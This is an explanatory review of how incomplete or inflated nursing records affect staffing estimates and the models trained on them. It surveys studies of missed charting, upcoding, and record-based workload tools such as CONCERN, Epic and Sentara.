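Iula, Ialungo and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of Care*, compared the completeness of records with staffing on 30 wards of an Italian teaching hospital. Nurses had recorded a pain assessment for half of the 12,513 patients and a body mass index for 45%. Each additional nursing hour per patient day was associated with a rise of 22 percentage points in the share of patients with a recorded body mass index, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (confidence interval 2 to 42 points). For pain assessments, the estimated rise was 10 points, and the data were also compatible with no effect.

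This effect is far larger than the one the English study found for vital signs, but the evidence is weaker. The English study used three years of daily data, while the Italian study compared ward averages, so wards with more nurses may have differed in other ways, such as training or habits. A blank could again mean that nobody weighed the patient or that nobody entered the result.

Nurses' accounts support a link between staffing and how complete records are. For *Record-keeping* (2018), Mutshatshi, Mothiba and colleagues interviewed 13 nurses in public hospitals in Limpopo, South Africa. One said the forms for a single admission took about an hour, and several blamed incomplete records on a shortage of staff. The nurses also ran out of paper forms, a problem that more staff would not have solved. In *Exploring multilevel determinants of nursing documentation quality in suicide care* (2026),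 Iranian nurses said they could record details carefully when the unit had enough nurses.

*Understanding Nursing Staff Perspectives on Fluid Balance Charting* (2025) describes how postponed entries end up missing or vague. Nordic nursing staff who were too busy to record what patients drank sometimes never did so. Others tried to fill in the chart at the end of the shift from estimates and patients' memories. One recalled adding up the totals at night and having to write "incomplete list".

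Some nurses fill gaps in the records with entries for care they did not give. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 12 nurses at a large hospital in Zhejiang, China. One said that when staff were very busy and a patient seemed fine, they would fill in an hourly reading based on readings from other times. Another described recording every patient in eight rooms as lying on their left side at ten o'clock and on their right at noon.

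A complete chart can still contain false entries, and their effect on an estimate of need depends on what was falsified. If patients need turning every two hours and nurses chart turns that never happened, the recorded need is about right, but the missed care doesn't appear in the chart. An invented normal reading can hide a patient's deterioration and so lower the estimate.

Researchers use the volume of charting to measure work. *A Scalable and Extensible Logical Data Model* (2024) argues that documentation could be a reasonable proxy for nursing workload, though it accepts that nurses do more than they record. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* (2026) uses audit logs, which time-stamp every action in the record system, to measure individual nurses' workload over six weeks. A nurse too busy to chart would appear to have a low workload by this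 measure. Heavy charting can also reflect concern about a patient, and some prediction models treat such charting as a warning sign.

The studies differ in which kinds of missing record they can identify:

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers could tell apart | Related to staffing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redfern and colleagues | Charted observations with the schedule | Late from on time, but not "not done" from "not charted" | Yes, daily |
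| Griffiths and colleagues (review) | Mostly nurses' recall | Care left undone from documentation left undone | Yes |
| De Marinis and colleagues | Observed care with records | Charted from uncharted care | Only to the amount of care given |
| Vanthienen and colleagues | Observed care with entries | Uncharted, late and less detailed entries | No |
| Imam and colleagues | Observed care with expected tasks | Care given from care not given | Yes |
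| Iula and colleagues | Filled fields with blank ones | Neither "not done" nor "not charted" | Yes, by ward average |

The fraction of unmet need that goes unrecorded (k in the model of the loop) depends on what patients needed, what they received and what nurses wrote at different staffing levels. None of these studies measured all of that, so none can provide a value for k.

### Score inflation in nursing tools

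There is less evidence of the opposite error, inflated scores. The best-known figure is that 59.3% of ratings on general and high-care wards were Level 1b, which led Meredith and colleagues to suspect upcoding from Level 0. Inflation to Level 1b would be plausible because it has a much larger staffing weight than Level 0, and whether a patient depends on nurses for "most" daily activities is a matter of judgement. Level 2 is harder to exaggerate because it depends on organ failure or specific treatments. The tool was also new to the hospital, so some errors may have come from inexperience. Safe-staffing managers at several hospitals told Meredith and colleagues that they had doubts about the accuracy of ward ratings.

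The researchers' innocent explanation, that dependent patients stay longer, could account for a large difference. Suppose that four of every ten patients admitted are dependent and stay 15 days, while the other six stay four days. The dependent patients then account for 60 of 84 patient days, or 71%, although they are 40% of admissions. If this is what happened, the 59.3% is not an error, because most of the patients the ward has to care for on a given day are dependent.

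Other figures from the hospital make this plausible. About a third of admissions involved people aged 80 or over, and a quarter lasted longer than ten days. On admission units, which assess patients before moving them to a ward, only 36.5% of ratings were Level 1b. That fits the explanation, but patients on those units are also more often acutely ill, so the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers had only the ward staff's ratings, and an independent assessor's ratings of the same patients would have helped.

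In the Chinese interviews, nurses admitted that risk was sometimes exaggerated, though not to obtain more nurses. One nurse told Wang and colleagues that staff sometimes deliberately gave patients a score of 18 or below on the Braden scale, which measures the risk of pressure ulcers. Lower scores mean higher risk, and only patients at 18 or below qualified for an extra charge. Another said that nurses might exaggerate a patient's risk score so that a doctor would order restraints the nurses believed the patient needed.

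If nurses exaggerate a pressure-ulcer score for billing, software that estimates need from their records will count the exaggeration as need. Removing the manual staffing score takes away one motive for inflating scores, but others, such as billing, remain.

Nurses may also work around a system because they think its rules are bad for patients. *Gaming the system to care for patients* (2019), a study of public home care in Norway, describes nurses who got around a management system that measured their work in minutes and numbers of patients. Their colleagues and nurse leaders appeared to accept it. Hospital nurses would have a similar motive if they believed that honest scores would leave patients without enough care. Neither this study nor the Chinese interviews can show how common such behaviour is or how much it changes an estimate.

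### Evidence from hospital billing

Researchers have measured inflation much better in hospital bills. Since 1983, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has paid hospitals a lump sum for each stay. The amount depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), which reflects the main diagnosis and any complications. Recording more complications can move the patient to a better-paid group.

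RAND's *Two-Thirds of the Growth in High Intensity Hospital Stays Not Explained* (2024) reports that the number of hospital discharges in the highest-intensity groups rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019, across 239 conditions in five states. Changes in patients' ages and existing illnesses, length of stay and the hospitals themselves would have produced a 13% rise. RAND attributes the rest to changes in coding and estimates that these brought in $14.6 billion in extra payments in 2019. Some of these changes may have made the records more accurate, because hospitals that used to leave out real complications now have a reason to record them.

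The effect is not always so large. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* (2021) examined whether hospitals recorded more complications where doing so raised the price. The researchers found a very small association after adjusting for patients' characteristics, and none in the last five years of data. They suggest that hospitals may already have used most of their opportunities for upcoding.

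That study also used an indirect test that could work for nursing scores. When a hospital upcodes, it probably moves the sickest patients from the uncomplicated group into the complicated one, where they are among the least sick. Average severity then falls in both groups. If a ward started rating borderline Level 0 patients as Level 1b, the average age and early warning score should likewise fall at both levels. Meredith and colleagues could not have checked this, because their data gave the number of patients at each level without identifying them.

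Evidence from billing shows that people who classify patients respond to incentives, but it doesn't show how much nurses inflate staffing scores. According to *Upcoding in medicare* (2024), hospitals typically assign billing codes from the discharge summary, after the stay. A nurse usually scores a patient in the middle of a shift, with less time and scrutiny. The reward is also less certain. A higher billing code brings in a known sum for that patient, while a higher acuity score might bring an extra nurse that afternoon, a post next year, or nothing.

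A hospital gains from upcoding a bill because an insurer pays, but it has to pay for any extra staff that inflated acuity scores justify. Its finance managers therefore have more reason to challenge high acuity scores than high billing codes.

Finally, the two systems measure different things. *Physicians′ and Hospital Administrators′ Perspectives of Diagnosis‐Related Groups (DRGs) in High‐Income Countries* (2026) notes that patients in the same group can need very different amounts of nursing, depending on their mobility, behaviour and mental state. Payment for English mental health care may be a closer parallel, since clinicians themselves classify the patients. *Prospective payment systems and discretionary coding* (2018) discusses the concern that such classifications are open to manipulation, and the possibility that clinicians change a patient's treatment to fit a better-paid group.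 A nurse who ordered extra observations to raise a ward's score would be doing something similar, though the records would be accurate.

### Whether the errors cancel

In nursing, the evidence for missing records is stronger than the evidence for inflated scores. Observers in two countries have watched nurses give care that was never charted, whereas the evidence for inflation is a suspicious distribution of scores and a few interviews. But the feedback loop depends on how much more goes missing when staffing falls, and the evidence on that is weak. The best large study found a small effect for vital signs, and most of the other evidence comes from surveys and interviews. Measures of strain can also be incomplete, as in the Swiss study, which was missing a quarter of its workload ratings.

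The two errors could cancel out in a ward's average and still mislead managers from day to day. Suppose a ward needs 100 units of nursing time every day, and its nurses always score need 10% too high. On half of all days they keep full records, so the estimate is 110. On the other half they are short of staff and leave 18% of the need unrecorded, so the estimate is about 90. The average is about 100, which would be fine for deciding how many nurses to employ. But a manager who moved staff according to the daily estimates would take nurses away on the days when the ward was already short.

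Missing records and inflated scores also make each other harder to detect. Suppose a nurse rates a patient as Level 1b because he needs help with everything, but she has had no time to chart the help she gave. An auditor who compares the rating with the chart will find little to justify it and may conclude that the nurse inflated the score. If the hospital then lowers the rating, it replaces an accurate figure with one that is too low. Auditors who use this method assume that the chart is complete, and researchers who study missing records often assume that the nurse's account is accurate.

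None of the studies described here measured both missing records and inflated scores on the same wards. Wang and colleagues come closest, since nurses in one hospital told them about both, but the interviews don't show how often either happened. A proper measurement would need an independent assessment of each patient's needs, alongside the ward's own score, its charts and its staffing. That would be expensive, and nurses who knew an outsider was rating the same patients would probably score more carefully than usual.

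*Evaluating the effects of supplementing ward nurses on quality of newborn care* (2022) describes a plan to add nurses to Kenyan neonatal units, observe how much of the expected care babies received, and track how often nurses recorded vital signs. If records improved more than care did, some of the earlier gaps would have been in the charting rather than in the care itself. A similar trial on adult wards could also measure score inflation by having nurses and an outside assessor score the same patients before and after the extra staff arrived.

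## Tests of models that learn need from hospital records

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its predictions are as close as possible to known answers in past data. For a staffing model, these answers (the target variable) are usually the scores that nurses gave their patients. Researchers keep some of the data out of training, then compare the model's predictions with the answers in this held-out set. This test identifies models that have memorised their training data and would predict poorly on new data.

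A held-out test can't detect an error that all the records share. Suppose a ward needs 59 posts but is recorded as needing 49, and a model predicts 47. The prediction is 12 posts below the need, but the test measures only the 2-post difference between the prediction and the record. If every record in the hospital is too low by the same proportion, more data and a better algorithm might reduce that difference to zero, but the estimate would still be 10 posts too low.

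### The Southampton model

Meredith and colleagues started with 71,027 Safer Nursing Care Tool assessments from 44 wards at one English trust. The assessments did not identify patients, so the researchers matched them to admission records by ward and time. They kept only those where the hospital's computer showed as many patients on the ward as the nurses had counted, which removed 32%. The median score rose from 1.63 to 1.65 whole-time equivalent staff per patient, a change small enough that they took it as a sign that the selection had caused no systematic bias. But the two counts probably differ most often when patients are arriving and leaving, so some of the busiest hours may be missing.

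The target was the tool's staffing figure for the ward divided by the number of patients. The model had 27 predictors, nearly all of them averages or proportions for the patients then on the ward. They included:

- age, sex and the early warning score on admission
- the patient's route through the hospital, such as time since admission, transfers between wards, and arrival that day from an operating theatre or intensive care
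- diagnoses, including heart, kidney and lung disease, cancer, and seven groups of frailty conditions such as dementia, falls and incontinence
- two summary scores, one for other illnesses and one for the risk of death
- whether the ward was an admission unit

The researchers used a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each predictor and adds the results. The curve for average age, for example, could be flat up to 70 and steep after that, whereas an ordinary regression would fit a straight line. They trained the model on a random 75% of the assessments and tested it on the remaining 11,592, which came from 42 wards.

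| Result on the test set | WTE per patient | On a ward with 30 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.64 | 49.2 |
| Average difference between prediction and score | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.078 (4.9%) | 2.3 |
| Limits containing 95% of the differences | ±0.21 | ±6.3 |

After the allowance for leave, 2.3 posts provide a little under half a person on duty at any time, and 6.3 posts provide just over one. About 95% of the predictions were within 14% of the nurses' score. The researchers compare this with the 15% margin around measured demand within which staffing is considered acceptable under RAFAELA.

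The average error of 4.9% is small partly because the scores didn't vary much to begin with. The model explained 65% of their variance, and its root mean square error (which gives large errors extra weight) was 0.106 WTE per patient. By these figures, giving every ward the average score would have produced a root mean square error of about 0.18. On a ward with 30 patients, the model therefore reduced this error from about 5.4 posts to 3.2.

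Some of that improvement has little to do with patients. The most useful predictor was whether the ward was an admission unit. The tool's designers had set its multipliers about 10% higher for those units, so the model partly learned a number that was already built into the target.

The model tended to underestimate high workloads, for example on the renal transplant unit. Meredith and colleagues think that routine data may not capture what patients need after major surgery. They suggest that hospitals using the model consider adjusting estimates above 1.75 WTE per patient, or estimates for wards with high-care beds.

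The researchers also removed two wards after seeing the errors, because more than a third of the predictions for each fell outside the 95% limits. The predictions were too high on a private patient unit and too low on a surgical high-care unit. The researchers then refitted the model without these wards, so the published accuracy applies only to wards where it already worked fairly well. Another hospital would have to find out which of its own wards the model predicts poorly, presumably by scoring patients by hand for a while and comparing those scores with the predictions.

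The random split also makes the test easier. A ward's morning assessment could be in the training set and its afternoon assessment, with nearly the same patients, in the test set. The results therefore show how well the model fills gaps in the scores of wards it was trained on, which is easier than predicting scores for a new ward or a later year. An additive model is probably too rigid to memorise individual days, so the overlap may have mattered less here than with a more flexible one.

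The model can still identify a ward from its mix of patients. The proportion of men was a surprisingly strong predictor, and Meredith and colleagues suggest this may reflect single-sex wards for gynaecology or urology. If staff on a gynaecology ward habitually scored patients' need low, the model could learn to associate low need with female patients. Leaving whole wards out of the training data would test for this. The researchers say the model needs testing at other hospitals, where staff may apply the categories differently.

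### Whether automation would be objective

Meredith and colleagues claim that an automated system would be objective, which is true for some errors in the scores but not for others. Suppose the staff on one ward rate three Level 0 patients as Level 1b, which adds 2.2 posts at the 2013 multipliers. If other wards score similar patients correctly, the model's estimate will mostly follow the other wards' scores, and the extra posts will disappear.

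If every ward does the same thing, the target and the predictions would both be 2.2 posts too high everywhere, and the measured error would still be about 5%. If the upcoding suspected in this hospital's data was widespread, the measured error would not reveal it. Nor would it reveal a nurse shortage that lowered scores throughout the hospital.

The model weakens one path of the feedback loop. Most of its inputs are administrative, so its estimate doesn't drop when nurses fall behind with their charts, whereas a score computed from charted care would. Past shortages can still affect the estimate, because the model's weights come from scores that nurses gave between 2017 and 2020, under the staffing levels of that time.

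A few of the inputs depend more on nurses' charting. Incontinence and mobility problems count only if somebody has written them down. Hospitals also often code diagnoses well after admission, so a live version might have less information than the version the researchers tested. The researchers reply that most of the diagnoses are long-term conditions that may already be on file. An assessment they cite found that only 32 of England's 132 acute trusts had electronic nursing and medical notes, although the number was rising.

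The inputs that depend least on staffing change little during a stay, which is a serious weakness. Two 80-year-olds may have the same diagnoses and early warning score on admission, but by the fourth day one is waiting for a lift home while the other is acutely ill. The model estimates the same need for both, so it relies on each ward having the usual mix of patients who are recovering and getting worse. Daily vital signs and nursing entries would help distinguish such patients, but they would also let short staffing lower the estimate again.

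A hospital that replaces hand scoring with a model also stops producing the scores it would need to check or retrain that model. After a few years of new treatments and different patients, nobody would know whether the 4.9% figure still held, even as a measure of agreement with nurses.

### Models that use nurses' entries as inputs

A Brazilian model relies much more on what nurses write. *Nursing workload* (da Rosa, Vaz and Lucena, 2024) used records from 12 medical and surgical units of a large university hospital in Porto Alegre. Nurses there classify patients with the Perroca tool, which rates nine areas of care from one to four and uses the ratings to place each patient in one of four classes, from minimum to intensive. The researchers treated 43,871 of these assessments as their "gold standard". They trained a random forest, which combined the votes of 1,000 decision trees, to predict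 the class from the electronic records of 11,774 patients.

The model chose the right class 72% of the time. Always choosing semi-intensive care, the most common class, would have been right 51% of the time. The model identified only 46% of the patients whom nurses had classed as intensive, and fewer than half of the patients it labelled intensive were in that class. Like the Southampton model, it did badly with the patients who need the most nursing.

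The figures for the two models are not comparable, because the Brazilian figure is for individual patients and the English one is for ward averages, in which individual errors partly cancel. A ward estimate built from the Brazilian classifications could be fairly accurate if as many patients were rated too high as too low.

The most important inputs in every class were the 846 kinds of care item that nurses had prescribed, so the model may be partly predicting one of the nurses' judgments from another. If a nurse short of time writes a briefer care plan, the prediction could fall that same day. The English model mostly avoids this problem. Da Rosa and colleagues also left out patients who had been in hospital for less than 48 hours, because their records would contain less of the information the model used. The model was therefore never tested on new arrivals, who create a lot of work, as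 the Swiss workload ratings showed.

### Models trained on time and treatment

Researchers can train a model to predict something other than nurses' scores. Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward*, used the nursing time that patients received at a hospital in Chengdu, China. They counted each patient's nursing activities in the electronic records and multiplied each count by the activity's average time, which two observers had measured with stopwatches. A patient with four ten-minute infusions and six five-minute checks would be counted as receiving 70 minutes of care.

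A decision tree then sorted 30,410 patient days into groups with similar nursing times. In the final version, patients on the day of an operation or the day after fall into three groups, requiring 1.66, 2.82 and 4.15 hours of nursing a day. Patients on other days fall into two groups, requiring 0.96 and 3.42 hours. The researchers split their data by patient, so no patient was in both the training and the test set, and they collected new data on 357 patients about three years later. Both steps make this a stricter test than the random split in the English study.

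The target is weaker, however, because an activity adds no time if nurses skipped it or did it without charting it. Ren and colleagues noticed one such gap in the records, which showed zero nursing hours on the day of discharge, and excluded those days as abnormal.

Their rule for correcting the system would also close the feedback loop. If the predicted times differed significantly from the times observed in new data, they planned to adjust the predictions to match. If a ward had lost nurses since the original study and patients now got 20% less care, the rule would treat the old figures as wrong and lower them. The new data came from December 2022 to March 2023, when China had an enormous wave of COVID-19, so staffing on the ward may not have been normal.

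*Identifying Key Predictors of Nursing Workload in Emergency Infusion Rooms* describes a decision tree that predicts the daily utilisation rate of the treatment chairs, a measure of the intensity of nursing work that doesn't depend on nursing entries. Chairs are easy to count, but a patient having a simple drip and one who needs constant attention each occupy one chair. Once all the chairs are full, a longer queue doesn't change how many are occupied.

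In intensive care, Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, base staffing on the probability that each patient will need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, within 24 hours. Their framework smooths each probability over six hours and raises it to the power 1.2, which shrinks low probabilities more than high ones. It then adds the results to get an expected number of patients, μ, with a standard deviation σ. The number of nurses required is

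D = μ + 1.28σ, rounded up.

If 30 patients each have a 20% chance of needing the drug, the power reduces 0.2 to about 0.145, so μ is 4.3 and σ is 1.9. The unit then requires seven nurses, which includes a margin of 1.28σ for days when more patients than expected need the drug.

Yang and colleagues simulated 24-hour periods using real patient records from MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital database. Compared with staffing to the average alone, their method reduced the total shortage from 22.9 to 16.6 nurse-hours and raised the staffing cost from 19.9 to 23.4 units. Using a more accurate prediction model changed these results only slightly.

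The simulation measures shortage against the number of patients who later received a vasopressor. Staff are likely to record the drug even on a bad shift, so missing entries should have little effect on this measure. But it defines need very narrowly. A patient on a ventilator who needs no vasopressor adds nothing to the requirement, although British intensive care units provide roughly one nurse for every patient at that level of care. The researchers also tested what happens if the predicted probabilities drift, and the method still worked. That result doesn't answer the larger question of whether vasopressor use is a reasonable stand-in for nursing work.

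Large language models could read nurses' free-text notes, but published tests of one that estimates a ward's staffing are hard to find. Notes might record some of the need that charts omit. A chart may have no field for a wash that nobody gave, but a nurse might write that a patient is still waiting for one. A model that used such remarks would count some unmet need and so lower k, the share that leaves no trace. But somebody still needs time to write the remark, and if developers train the model to reproduce nurses' scores, it will learn to ignore what the scores leave out.

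### Charting as a sign of worry

CONCERN, an American early warning system, mainly uses the timing and frequency of nurses' record entries to predict which patients will deteriorate. Nurses often notice small changes, such as paler skin or slight confusion, that may not lead anyone to intervene at once, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more down, and the software looks for that pattern.

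Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, list the entries that count toward the score, including vital signs taken at unusual times, comments attached to a reading, medicines given as needed, and scheduled medicines that a nurse withheld. The software ignores the readings themselves, so a normal pulse taken at three in the morning can raise the score. It also searches nursing notes for 21 kinds of content, such as chest pain or a general concern.

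A logistic regression combines these signs from the previous 12 hours into an hourly score of green, yellow or red. To avoid too many alarms, the design aimed for 2–3% of patients to be red and 20–25% yellow (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). On past data, a red score distinguished patients who would deteriorate 48 hours later from other patients about as well as a high score on two standard systems based on vital signs did six hours ahead.

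The system then did well in a randomised trial, a test that very few hospital prediction models have undergone. The trial assigned 74 units in two health systems to either CONCERN or usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patient Safety Solutions reports a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay, based on 60,893 hospital stays. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, which would make sense if staff were acting sooner.

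The trial is strong evidence that charting patterns contain useful information about patients, but weaker evidence about how a shortage of nurses affects that signal. Suppose a nurse usually enters vital signs three times in 12 hours, and six times for a patient who worries her. On a badly staffed shift she manages two and four. The worrying patient still has twice as many entries as the others, but only one more than an ordinary patient on an ordinary day. If the score's thresholds were set from past data, it could stay green. If the nurse instead drops only the routine checks, the extra entries for the worrying patient remain, and so does the signal.

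The evidence is mixed on which of these happens. In the English study of vital signs, staffing had only a small effect on how many observations nurses missed, which is encouraging. But CONCERN also depends on comments and notes, and surveys suggest that nurses are more likely to neglect documentation than vital signs.

Late entries are a further problem for an hourly score. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, says that staff may take all vital signs on time but enter them later as the shift gets busier. She adds that charting habits differ between units and even between nurses on the same unit. Rossetti and colleagues also list a nurse's patient load among the things that change charting. Some clinicians who tried a prototype warned them about late, batched entries, though software can detect these.

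Both health systems introduced CONCERN during the pandemic, in October 2020 and October 2021, so it can evidently be useful on busy wards. But the trial compared units at whatever staffing they had, so the warnings could have been weaker on the worst-staffed shifts even though the system helped on average.

CONCERN was not designed to allocate nurses, and using it that way would be risky. If a hospital sent staff to the wards with the most yellow and red patients, the extra nurses would have time to make more checks and comments, which would make those wards look more worrying. Nurses on short-staffed wards would make fewer entries, so their wards would look less worrying. This is the same runaway feedback as in the policing model. Nurses might also learn that an extra set of vital signs can turn a patient yellow. Gleason thinks this could be good if it encourages them to show their concern.

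### The audit of cost as a measure of health need

The best-documented harm from a badly chosen target comes from American health insurance. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted each patient's costs for the following year.

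The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients from both groups, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

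The software did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients, so a test of predicted against actual cost would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias came from predicting cost as a measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions because they received less care. Likely reasons include poorer access to doctors and less trust in them.

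A staffing model trained on delivered nursing time could make the same mistake about patients on short-staffed wards. A nurse's dependency score is probably a better target, since she can rate a patient as dependent even if nobody has had time to help him.

Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much the target matters by training new models to predict different targets from the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

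The researchers could find the error because they had measures of health other than cost, including blood pressure and blood sugar results. Even these may have understated the gap, since a person who rarely sees a doctor can have undiagnosed conditions. In the English and Brazilian studies, by contrast, the nurses' score was both the target and the only standard for judging the predictions.

The audit led New York's insurance and health regulators to write to UnitedHealth Group within days, in October 2019. They told the company, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2021 Obermeyer and colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what an algorithm ought to predict and compare that with what it does predict. For the Southampton model, that would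 mean comparing the nursing time patients need with the score that nurses gave them.

A 2024 US federal rule requires health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use for decisions about patient care. This duty took effect in May 2025. In its commentary, the health department said the rule does not apply to tools used for staffing.

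## Record-based scores in use and nurses' reports of them

Several American hospital systems already compute nursing workload from electronic records many times a day. The scores from Epic and Sentara described here use fixed rules. Designers decide in advance how many points a charted dressing change or an ordered infusion is worth, and the software adds them up. Learned models, such as the one from Southampton, get their weights from past data. Missing entries can lower both kinds of score. Retraining a learned model on incomplete records can also lower its weights, while fixed point values change only when somebody edits the rules.

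### How charting becomes points

Epic, one of the largest suppliers of electronic records in the United States, includes a work intensity score in its software. According to *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores and Nurse Perceptions* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021), many rules give a patient points for assessments, admission or discharge, medicines, risks, help with daily activities, wounds, and lines, drains and airways. The software uses orders and nurses' own entries to determine how often each task comes up. The score changes as staff enter new data, and each nurse's total is the sum of their patients' scores.

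The points have no unit of measurement and no maximum. At the hospital that Womack and colleagues studied, nurses on the adult acute ward started a shift with 554 points on average and nurses on the labour ward with 96. The score is meant for comparing patients or assignments within a unit, so these averages don't show that labour nurses do a sixth of the work. To convert scores into a number of nurses, a hospital also needs a rule for how many points one nurse can handle. If it bases that rule on its own past staffing, it will build any past shortage into the rule.

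Sentara Health, which has 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, built a nursing workload score based on how many minutes each task takes. Kelsey Jones, the nurse who coordinates the project, explains the method in *Nursing Workload Tool to Assist With Unit Staffing*, an interview by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. Her team asked nurses which tasks to include, then surveyed nurses on how long each task took them, including fetching supplies and charting. About 2,000 medical and surgical nurses gave valid answers, and a group of experienced nurses reviewed the results and set a final time for each task. An equation converts the minutes into points, and programmers linked each task to a specific field in the electronic record. A patient gains points when a nurse fills in that field or a doctor enters an order. The software recalculates the total every two hours.

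The Academy of Medical-Surgical Nurses (AMSN) calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm" and says it began with 150 tasks and now has more than 280. More than 100 nursing units use it.

Fixed times protect the score from one error in timing studies. If the agreed time for a wash is 20 minutes, a nurse who rushes through it in 14 still adds 20 minutes to the patient's workload. But the survey asked nurses how long tasks were taking them, so a nurse who had rushed washes for years might well have answered 14. The score also leaves out any wash that nobody charts.

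Late charting can distort a score that hospitals use every two hours. Suppose two nurses each do an hour of work between seven and nine in the morning. One charts as she goes, but the other is too busy to chart until half past ten, so the nine o'clock score includes only the first nurse's hour. If the charge nurse, who runs the shift, used only the scores to assign the next admission, she would give it to the second nurse. Orders should reduce this error, since they can add points before anyone has done the work. Jones says the tool needs no extra charting but has highlighted the need to chart in real time, which "continues to be a struggle".

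### How Sentara checks its score

After launching the tool, Jones's team showed nurses their patients' scores and asked whether the scores reflected the work. On the intermediate care units, nurses pointed to a bedbound patient who needed complete help with eating. The record did not distinguish partial from complete help precisely enough, so the team changed the tool to capture the difference. Such checks can find work that the rules miss if someone on the ward notices it.

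The second check was statistical. By Jones's account, the team examined scores more than three standard deviations above the median, looked for the tasks responsible, and corrected the algorithm where necessary. This is a sensible way to find double counting, but a patient whose care went uncharted will have a low score. If a hospital investigates only high scores, its corrections will tend to lower the estimates and leave under-recording uncorrected.

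AMSN reports that Sentara also audits charts after each update. An auditor can check whether the software counted everything in the chart, but can't tell from the chart what work nurses did without recording it or never had time to do.

Sentara's charge nurses use the scores, along with their own judgement, to divide patients among the nurses on duty. The scores also affect how many nurses a unit has. In one cardiac surgery intensive care unit, about 5% of patients had very high scores, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected from a bell curve. Jones says these data helped to justify moving the unit to a more generous staffing grid, the table a hospital uses to set nurse numbers from patient numbers. An equally busy unit that charted less would have had more difficulty making the same case.

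### UCLA Health's yearly comparison

UCLA Health in Los Angeles introduced a workload score in its record system in 2021 and compares it with nurses' opinions every year. UCLA Health's *Nurses' feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes the validation of early 2024, in which nurses ranked the patients they had that day from most to least difficult and reported the tool's score for each. The organisers then checked whether the scores were in the same order.

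Bedside nurses returned 1,467 surveys, of which 174, or 12%, showed a mismatch. The share was 14% in intensive care, 12% on medical, surgical and children's wards, and 10% in perinatal care. UCLA's target is at least 80% agreement, which the tool has exceeded every year.

The organisers asked volunteer nurses to review the charts for the causes of the mismatches. Clinical nurses returned 77 reviews and charge nurses 35, so at least 62 mismatches went unexplained. The nurses found causes such as late or missing documentation, medicines or transfusions that had already finished, and a lack of entries for psychosocial care and care management. In other cases the patient had just arrived, moved or gone home. The reviews confirm that gaps in charting distort a score that nurses use every day, though UCLA Health does not give a count for each cause.

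Comparing a nurse's ranking of her patients with the tool's tests only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how large the distortion is. Suppose a nurse has four patients whose correct scores would be 40, 60, 80 and 120. If she charts only 70% of the work for each, the tool shows 28, 42, 56 and 84. Her ranking still matches the tool's, but the total has dropped from 300 to 210, and she may appear to have room for another patient. Uneven charting produces a mismatch only if it changes the order. A nurse too busy to chart properly for any of her patients could therefore count as evidence that the tool works.

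Agreement by chance is also more likely when a nurse has few patients. Random scores would match a nurse's ranking of two patients half the time, but a ranking of four only once in 24. Intensive care nurses usually have one or two patients, yet their units had the lowest agreement. The nurses also reported the tool's scores in the same survey, so the scores may have influenced some of their rankings.

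The match rate was 98% after the first year and just under 90% in 2024. Ida Anderson, a director of nursing at UCLA, thinks it fell because nurses have since thought of more work that ought to be in the record. That is plausible, and would mean the fall reflects better scrutiny rather than a worse tool. But later charting, a different mix of patients or more candid answers could also have lowered the rate. Anderson considers the mismatches more useful than the percentage because they show the team what to fix.

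She also says the exercise proved objectively that charge nurses were distributing work evenly. This is less convincing, because charge nurses use the same score to plan assignments, so equal totals might only mean that they had followed the score.

### A comparison with nurses' views of their assignments

Womack and colleagues tested Epic's score differently, at an academic medical centre in Portland, Oregon, that was introducing it with Epic's standard rules. For 12 weeks in 2018, they recorded each nurse's total score at the start of the shift. About four hours later, a colleague asked the nurse whether her assignment had been appropriate, "considering both the number of patients and the care they required". She answered on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers hid the scores from bedside staff to avoid influencing the answers. They collected 2,521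 pairs of scores and ratings from 454 nurses.

| Unit | Average score per nurse | Ratings that agreed the assignment was appropriate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care | 476 | 94.7% | −0.23 |
| Medical intensive care | 328 | 93.9% | −0.19 |
| Mother and baby | 312 | 92.6% | −0.15 |
| Children's acute care | 359 | 90.6% | −0.15 |
| Adult acute care | 554 | 91.8% | −0.13 |
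| Labour and delivery | 96 | 98.3% | −0.09 |

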